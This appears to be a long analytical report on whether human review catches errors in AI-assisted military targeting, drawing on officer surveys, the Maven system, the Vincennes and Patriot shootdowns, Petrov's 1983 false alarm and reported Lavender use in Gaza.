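In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine scenarios in which US forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology during a major war, and rated how much they would trust it. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilian casualties. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating.

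Civilian casualties affected officers' trust in AI the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, and US regulation raised trust almost as much. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

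Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that senior officers have reservations about AI and care about its effects on civilians. But the survey asked officers for their views on a technology and didn't test whether they would rely on its advice. Radiologists in an earlier experiment rated AI advice lower but still relied on it. The scenarios also told the officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians it had harmed, whereas an officer approving a real strike has to decide before knowing the outcome.

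The sample was also small. The journal article describes it as representative of senior officers at the two colleges. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko calls it a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole.

A follow-up gives reason for caution about the West Point result. In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers, took the same survey. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets were wary of AI when it contradicted what they could see in a picture, but young officers may be less wary when accepting its errors seems necessary to win.

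### Fatigue and orders

The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish a survey, whereas a reviewer in wartime may be at the end of a long night shift. The cadets were also in no danger, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft.

Researchers have begun to test the effects of fatigue. In the 2025 study *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve performance when participants were alert. Tired participants used it no differently from alert ones, and their detection performance with it did not fall. However, fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms, which matters for review because someone sure of a mistaken identification is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

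The West Point experiment also did not measure omission errors. Participants gave only one answer when no adviser was available, so the researchers could not see whether people become less careful when software does not alert them. After Skitka's training, students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events, so a low rate of commission errors among cadets is a poor guide to how many omission errors they would make.

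No cadet had to justify an answer to a superior, either. Cadets who disagreed with the AI only had to keep their first answer, whereas an officer who disagrees with a targeting system may have to stop an operation that a commander wants to continue. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants, staff will make mistakes even when no individual is biased towards the machine. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

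## How do military organisations weaken review?

Commanders can weaken review without telling anyone to check less. People other than the reviewer decide how many cases arrive, how long each may take, what the screen displays and what happens after a refusal, so even an alert and sceptical reviewer can approve a wrong target. There are often good reasons for these decisions, such as the need to hit a missile launcher before it moves.

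### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a US decision-support system. It gathers data from satellites and other sensors, highlights images for analysts to examine, and sends a proposed strike up the chain of command for approval. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

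*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise. It reports that the corps matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used roughly 20.

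Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details and does not compare how many wrong targets the two cells approved. Officials have since repeated the staffing comparison. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency said the team of 20 could "match and even exceed" the old cell. Kahn and colleagues describe the change as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but Probasco's figures are for staff numbers.

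Probasco explains that without Maven, staff collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand, and can make mistakes at each step. Much of what the 2,000 people did was probably this kind of work rather than checking, and automating it may well have removed some errors.

Even so, it seems unlikely that the checking survived intact. If 20 people produce what 2,000 did, working similar hours, they spend a hundredth of the staff time on each target. Even if they did nothing but check, they could spend as long checking each target as the old cell did only if checking had taken up no more than 1% of the old cell's work. That seems very unlikely for an organisation that chose bombing targets.

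Less staff time does not necessarily mean more errors, since software can instantly compare a set of coordinates with every entry on a no-strike list. Some human checking also moved to an earlier stage. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and one of them, MORSE Corporation, tested its algorithms continuously. Such testing can show that an algorithm misses tanks in snow, but not that a particular building became a school last year. In a large cell, a clerk copying out the coordinates might happen to know the street. The loss of that check would have gone unrecorded because nobody would have listed the clerk as a safeguard.

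### Speed as the measure of success

Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have to make a decision every 72 seconds. The goal is less dangerous than a quota of strikes, because decisions to dismiss a target also count towards it. But a reviewer who needs 20 minutes to find out what is inside a warehouse would fall 16 decisions behind.

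General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its leaders by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether they finished each piece of software on schedule. Probasco presents this as good management because it let the team drop ideas that did not help soldiers. But efficiency is a poor measure of review, because a wrong approval improves the figures as much as a correct one unless someone later discovers the mistake.

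When software speeds up targeting, a commander with a tempo goal is more likely to use the saved time for the next target than to let the reviewer check a second source. Handing over a target now takes less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. Her claim about cross-checking is a reporter's judgement, and no published error rate confirms it.

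Senior leaders also press for speed. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, opened its AI strategy that January with a section on "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy declares "speed wins" and promises to manage "cycle time and adoption rates". These seem to measure how quickly staff receive and adopt software, not how quickly they strike. But the department also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless it comes from a statute. Read literally, that power covers testing and training rules that exist only as department policy.

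Training has lagged behind deployment. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Around that time, Army instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for its operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, but it is not much time to learn where the software tends to fail.

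### Orders to trust the system

Air defence has the longest record of what happens when armed forces automate tasks one at a time. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems whose crews had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had gradually moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it. In some modes, operators could do little except veto the system's actions, and had only a few seconds to do so.

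Operators kept a role after each upgrade, but the job that remained was small and extremely difficult. They had to notice when a usually reliable system was wrong, often without understanding how it classified targets. Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate as fast as the system operates, and the word "control" has come to mean less with each upgrade.

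The US Army made review harder for its Patriot missile crews. It trusted the system's automatic mode so much that it cut their training and experience between the two wars with Iraq. Investigators of Patriot's mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Army had reason to do this, because a crew that hesitates during a heavy missile attack may respond too late. But operators trained this way are doing as instructed when they trust the software, and a lesson on automation bias would contradict the rest of their course.

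A legal requirement for human approval did not prevent any of this. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, concluded that armed forces could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

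Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, so their study cannot show how often crews stopped a mistaken attack. They also argue that these practices have created an unspoken international norm under which a minimal human role is acceptable. That is harder to establish, because governments rarely explain what role they consider acceptable. However, Bode and Watts document that armed forces adjusted their tactics after the accidents but kept adding automation, which fits their argument.

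At the United Nations meeting in Geneva in June 2026, Bode applied the argument to decision-support systems, warning that an operator's presence does not guarantee judgement or control. The operator needs "human agency", the capacity to act intentionally and affect the outcome. Bode recommended channels for users to challenge outputs and report problems to people who worked on earlier stages of the system, and written records to carry concerns up the chain of command. Bode added that these measures would work only in an organisation that is open to feedback. A unit under pressure to approve targets faster may not be open to it.

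### The cost of refusing

Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. This should make reviewers reluctant to approve a doubtful strike. But the design of the system determines which choice counts as inaction. When the human is in the loop, an attack needs their approval, so hesitation delays it. If the weapon is switched to a mode where the human is on the loop, the attack proceeds unless they intervene, and the same hesitation lets it go ahead.

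Explaining refusals also takes time away from checking. Suppose a reviewer has 50 cases to decide in an hour, can approve each with one click, and must spend four minutes explaining each refusal. Ten refusals take 40 minutes, leaving an average of 24 seconds to examine each case. The reviewer soon learns to refuse less, even if no superior complains. Bode's call for better records is sensible, but an armed force that demands reasons only for refusals would make this problem worse. It could also ask for reasons for a sample of approvals.

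Rank can make it personally risky to object to a strike. An officer who doubts a target may be junior to the commander who wants to strike it, and that commander may influence the officer's next promotion. If the officer refuses a valid target and the enemy later uses it to kill friendly troops, everyone will know who refused, whereas a mistaken approval may never come to light. These incentives are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how strongly they affect target reviewers.

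### Errors that arrive with the target list

Choices made earlier in the process also affect how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose software scores people as suspected fighters, and a commander accepts scores above 90. This produces 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 1,000 names, of which 300 are wrong. The same reviewers now face 400 errors instead of 100 and have half as long for each name. Even if they still catch 70% of the errors, the number they miss rises from 30 to 120. A study of the reviewers' behaviour alone would not show that the lower threshold caused the increase.

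Some errors begin years before a system is used, when officials and contractors design it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that research on military accidents concentrates too much on what crews did and too little on how armed forces buy software. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, contractors specify, design and build a system before its users have much chance to comment. As a result, Ding says, crews get confusing displays, developers miss faults that would appear only in real use, and faults are too expensive to fix by the time users report them.

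The steering system of the USS *John S. McCain*, the destroyer that hit a tanker in 2017, had several of these problems. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people. Operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The captain had grown used to running the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because its automated functions were hard to understand. These workarounds were reasonable responses to a bad design, but they left the crew less protected. Long shifts and staff shortages had also left the sailors on the bridge "acutely fatigued".

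By contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, whose planning tool helped organise the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, developers consulted its users and made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding studied only US cases, and the only success among them is an airlift in which a software error could have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport, so it offers limited evidence about choosing targets.

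Maven's developers also followed the approach that Ding recommends. They worked in 90-day cycles, and engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they helped the developers improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had declined, which is good evidence that military users do not accept all of a machine's output.

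This experience partly contradicts the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. Developers can keep changing software like Maven, but users can report only the faults they notice. A soldier can see that the software has labelled an empty field as a tank, but may never learn that a house on the target list contained a family. Quick feedback is therefore likely to improve displays and image recognition sooner than it reduces wrongful strikes.

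### Who takes the blame

By the time a commander approves a strike, engineers have trained the software, analysts have examined its output and a lawyer may have reviewed the file. Each of them can assume that someone else has checked a doubtful point. The number of people involved also makes it hard to say who was responsible after an accident. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has called this "the problem of many hands".

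Blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this pattern through civilian accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed, and managers had left a recurring filter problem unresolved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were off. Yet within days the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

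Certification rules can produce the same result. Elish notes that under US standards, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official record lists a human error but no machine error, although psychologists have long known that people are bad at sudden takeovers. A military rule that treats human approval as the final safeguard could divide responsibility in the same way.

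Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard about the accidents. Elish's evidence is mainly case histories and press coverage, so it shows how people assign blame but not how often they get it wrong.

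Misplaced blame weakens later review because an organisation that has blamed a person has less reason to fix the system. Ding found more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the USS *Vincennes*, and none to the company that developed the ship's combat system. He explains that boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. Fear of blame gives the next reviewer no more information about the target, though it might make them more careful.

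Involving many people can also help. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* includes designers and campaign planners among those who can exercise control, long before anyone fires. This works if they check independently. Two independent reviewers who each catch half the errors will together catch 75%. If the second trusts the first and examines only one case in ten, the pair will catch about 53%.

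### The checks that armed forces create

Armed forces also have more ways to control their staff than most employers do. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she argues that militaries can shape how people use a system through testing, doctrine, procedures and rigorous training, and might become better at managing AI than private companies. In her example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer flies that manoeuvre more safely than they do. An order to trust a machine can be right if the task is narrow and the military has tested the machine thoroughly.

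The main checks on targeting apply at different stages. Rules of engagement determine in advance which targets forces may attack and who must approve an attack. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians the weapon would harm, and if the estimate is high, the decision may go to a more senior commander. Legal advisers assess whether the attack would be lawful. After the operation, units review what went wrong.

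There is good evidence that military organisations can manage dangerous technology. Researchers who studied US aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines found excellent safety records, which they attributed to experienced crews, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from failure. Ding replies that in many of the operations they studied, such as non-combat flying, safety did not have to compete with other goals. In a major war, a targeting cell would have to balance safety against such goals.

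### Do the checks survive a higher tempo?

There is little public evidence on this question, but some comes from the Patriot missile system. After the 2003 accidents, new rules of engagement required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to request authorisation. The rule kept human review in place and probably protected friendly pilots, but it made the system far less useful against ballistic missiles.

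Army researchers later ran training trials meant to strengthen human control of Patriot, but the trials did not go as planned and repeated many of the known problems. Bode and Watts report that the trials never led to significant changes in training. The Navy did better after the *McCain* collision. It surveyed its crews, found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and decided to add physical throttles.

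Even a good review comes too late for strikes that have already happened, and at a higher tempo more strikes happen before the review ends. If investigators need a week to find a fault in the target data, a force making 100 strikes a day will carry out 700 in that time, and a force making 1,000 a day will carry out 7,000. US forces reached the higher pace on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, when Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

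There seems to be no public study of whether legal advisers or estimates of civilian harm catch fewer errors as the pace of targeting rises. If a lawyer spends ten minutes on each target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes about 21 eight-hour shifts, and reviewing 5,000 takes about 104. Not every target that Maven processes becomes a proposed strike, so the real need may be much smaller. But if a force proposes five times as many strikes without adding lawyers, its lawyers must spend less time on each case or review a smaller share of cases.

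Rules that commanders set in advance should hold up better, because software can enforce some of them automatically. For example, it could block strikes on any building that has not been photographed in the past 24 hours. This rule would slow the campaign whenever recent photographs were scarce, and commanders would then have to decide whether to wait or relax it.

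## What do air-defence and nuclear-warning incidents show?

People have made fatal mistakes both by believing an automated weapon system that was wrong and by misreading one that had the right data. In at least one case, an officer correctly doubted a computer that reported a nuclear attack. The evidence for the fatal mistakes comes from official inquiries into a US cruiser's attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. The account of the Soviet false alarm of 1983 rests mostly on what the officer, Stanislav Petrov, later told journalists.

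### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The plane left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines a long-range radar with displays and missile controls, detected the plane immediately. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

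The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. Its transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, sent only a type of code that both civil and military aircraft use.

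About three minutes into the flight, the sailor responsible for identification saw a different code, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The sailor had to move the equipment's query window by hand to follow the aircraft, and the window was still over the area around the airfield, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the aircraft's symbol on the ship's large screens. Officers then saw the mistaken label alongside accurate radar data.

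Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. He was concentrating on the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had sent equipment falling around the control room. The crew broadcast repeated warnings and got no answer, probably because the airliner's pilot was not monitoring the emergency frequency. One officer saw that the aircraft was climbing and told Rogers it might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar.

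When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. It was actually climbing past 11,000 feet, and the sailor's own console would have shown this. The large screens could not display altitude, and the senior air-defence officer passed on the report without checking the console in front of him. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

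Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor, convinced that an attack was under way, had unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor had called out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and others had mistaken the numbers for altitudes. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

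Correct information might not have saved the airliner. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, and General George Crist, who reviewed their report, thought the false altitude might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He argued that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked, and that without the F-14 label the crew would still have had an "unidentified assumed hostile" contact. Local guidance, which Crist ordered corrected, required crews to presume that every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy. Rogers therefore needed evidence that the aircraft was harmless, and the ship's sensors could provide little.

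The official record contradicts the claim by Kahn and colleagues, in their West Point paper, that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis supplied accurate altitude, speed and transponder data, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Under stress and working with confusing equipment, they misread the data and drew a false conclusion.

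This affects the choice of remedy, because telling sailors to trust computers more would not have moved the query window. A large altitude display, which Crowe recommended, might have exposed the false report. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He also withdrew the only administrative censure the inquiry had produced, US Department of Defense records show.

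A crew member on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, recalled having correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat to that ship. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

### Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

Late on 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence system in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for a missile that seemed to be heading straight for them. They queried the object's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. They had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

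The crew followed their rules and checked the classification by querying the aircraft's transponder. But Patriot's software treated the lack of a transponder reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the query mostly repeated evidence already used in the classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

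The software's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado's normal descent matched them. The British investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq. They concluded that a short delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

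After this accident, commanders added a human step, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) from his experience as an Army psychologist. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

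The officer had in effect approved an attack without realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that this information did not reach operators' training. The Army also admitted, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky.

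Trust in Patriot had some basis, however. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them caused damage or deaths. US units made 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft.

The same two mistakes were a much smaller share of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate per flight can make a large share of engagements wrong. A crew looking at an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false, and a low error rate per flight can make that share seem much smaller than it is.

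The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley reports that the Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. But in tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

### The warning that Petrov doubted

On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and that relations with the United States were tense. Shortly after midnight, the system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more.

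Petrov's orders were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the launch-detection system, which had only recently entered service, RFE/RL reports. A third reason was that the ground radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. This reason was weak at first, because the radars could not have seen real missiles until minutes after launch, but it grew stronger as time passed. The cause turned out to be a satellite error.

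Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also knew the satellite system well enough to doubt it, had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and could wait for evidence from a separate sensor. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and no broader air picture, and they worked in a military culture where they were expected to trust the screen.

Accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world go beyond the evidence. He did not control any missiles, and the people above him might also have recognised the alarm as false. The Daily Kos blog post *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that a warning of five missiles triggered an automatic alert to the general staff. If so, senior officers already knew about the warning, and Petrov's contribution was to tell them whether to believe it. This was still important because they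 would have had only minutes to decide on a response.

Petrov also had little formal freedom to doubt the system. He had discretion in practice, because somebody had to interpret the data, but he used it at personal risk. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted by Ingram, wrote that Petrov was "relentlessly interrogated afterward" and never rewarded. Other officers could reasonably have concluded that reporting the alarm was safer for their careers.

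*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons, an idea behind the 2024 US-China statement. But an agreement that requires a human decision does not ensure that the person deciding will know the system as well as Petrov did or be as willing to contradict it.

Petrov also interpreted missing evidence differently. The *Vincennes* crew treated the airliner's radio silence as a sign of hostility, and the Patriot crew did the same when they received no signal from the Tornado's transponder. Petrov took the lack of radar detections as a sign that there was no attack. The perceived danger of waiting may explain much of this difference. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* the year before the *Vincennes* incident, and Rogers believed he could lose his ship if he hesitated.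 For Petrov, a false report of an attack could have been far more dangerous than a delay. Rules about what to assume when evidence is missing may affect such decisions as much as people's attitudes towards computers do.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Doctrine and training can lead people to use similar machines in very different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows this by comparing Patriot with Aegis. Both systems let people identify and engage targets by hand. Both can also identify targets automatically and either propose them for a person to attack or attack them unless a person intervenes.

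The study describes the Army as biased towards the Patriot system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had increased confidence in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

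The Navy, by contrast, preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft or missile that Aegis tracks, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for querying transponders could fail.

Design plays a smaller part in this comparison because the two systems work similarly, though the study cites the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's displays and software did not suit the conditions of the 2003 war. Elsewhere, the study uses Airbus and Boeing to illustrate how design can affect trust. Airbus limits what pilots can make an aircraft do, while Boeing lets them override the limits, and both approaches have generally worked well when pilots understood them.

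Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither the Army's approach nor the Navy's prevents every accident, which is clear from the shootdowns. Their evidence that doctrine and training explain the difference is weaker. The Navy manual they quote appeared three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from it. The manual is also less cautious than it first seems, because it tells sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and the correct reply does not come. Self-defence rules allowed the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to act on much the same assumption.

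The two services also had different missions. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending ground forces from ballistic missiles, which can require a faster response than an aircraft does. Comparing Army practice over time avoids some of this problem. Hawley writes that when the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. This change is better evidence that doctrine matters, although the Army had also upgraded the system and begun using it against a new kind of target.

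Design probably deserves more weight than the CSET study gives it. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Patriot operated in much more crowded skies, and its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement before the system fired.

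Operators cannot correct some design faults. *Machine Failing* describes a Patriot accident from the 1991 war in which the computer had run for so long that it could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but they did not prioritise the upgrade because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Even a more sceptical crew would not have known what was wrong.

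### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to know how many wrong classifications the crews saw and how many they rejected. Inquiries usually begin after a disaster, so they rarely count the mistakes that people caught.

False alarms seem to have far outnumbered shootdowns in 2003. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist and wondered whether they were real. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, run in shouting "Don't shoot!"

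The crews' detection rate cannot be calculated from shootdowns alone, because it also depends on how many false targets they saw, and no public source gives that number. Crews who fired at two false targets would have a detection rate of 98% if they had seen 100, but 50% if they had seen only four. The 18% figure does not help, because it is the share of engagements that were wrong, which excludes the targets crews rejected.

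Petrov's case is even less informative as a statistic. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Even that range assumes a randomly chosen case, and Petrov's is famous because he was right. Few people would have heard of an officer who passed on a false warning that a superior then dismissed.

The cases are good evidence against telling operators simply to trust the machine or to distrust it. Greater doubt might have saved the Tornado, and closer attention to Aegis's data might have saved the airliner. Hawley, who is very critical of Patriot, still thinks a mass missile attack would require a high level of automation, because the attack could overwhelm crews who insisted on too much control. Operators need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong and have a way to check in the time available.

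None of these systems was a modern machine-learning system. Engineers had written Patriot's classification criteria, so investigators could identify which ones had caused it to mistake a Tornado for a missile. A system that learns its own criteria from data may make mistakes that are harder to predict or explain, so operators would find it harder to know what to doubt. Someone reviewing a planned strike may also have hours to look for other evidence, whereas the Patriot crew did not. Error rates from these incidents would therefore be a poor guide to today's targeting software, even if researchers could calculate them. The human and organisational problems are more likely to recur, since a wrong label on a shared screen can mislead a control room whether a sailor or a neural network put it there.

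## What do Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show about human review of AI-assisted targeting?

In Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have used software to find or propose targets much faster than staff could by hand, usually with a person still approving the attack. Most of what is publicly known about these approvals comes from unnamed soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists. They describe several ways review failed and one occasion when it stopped a mistake at the last moment. Nobody has published how many proposed targets reviewers rejected.

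### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly allowed this knowing that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) cites a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets.

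Israel's military disputes this account of the human role, but Nover notes that it did not deny that Lavender exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but says that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. This does not answer the most serious allegation, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision, and the software's output was still formally advice.

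The 20-second figure may come from very few people. The excerpt attributes it to one source, while a later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers" and adds that many of them checked only that the target was a man. Neither passage gives an average for the army or the number of officers who worked this way.

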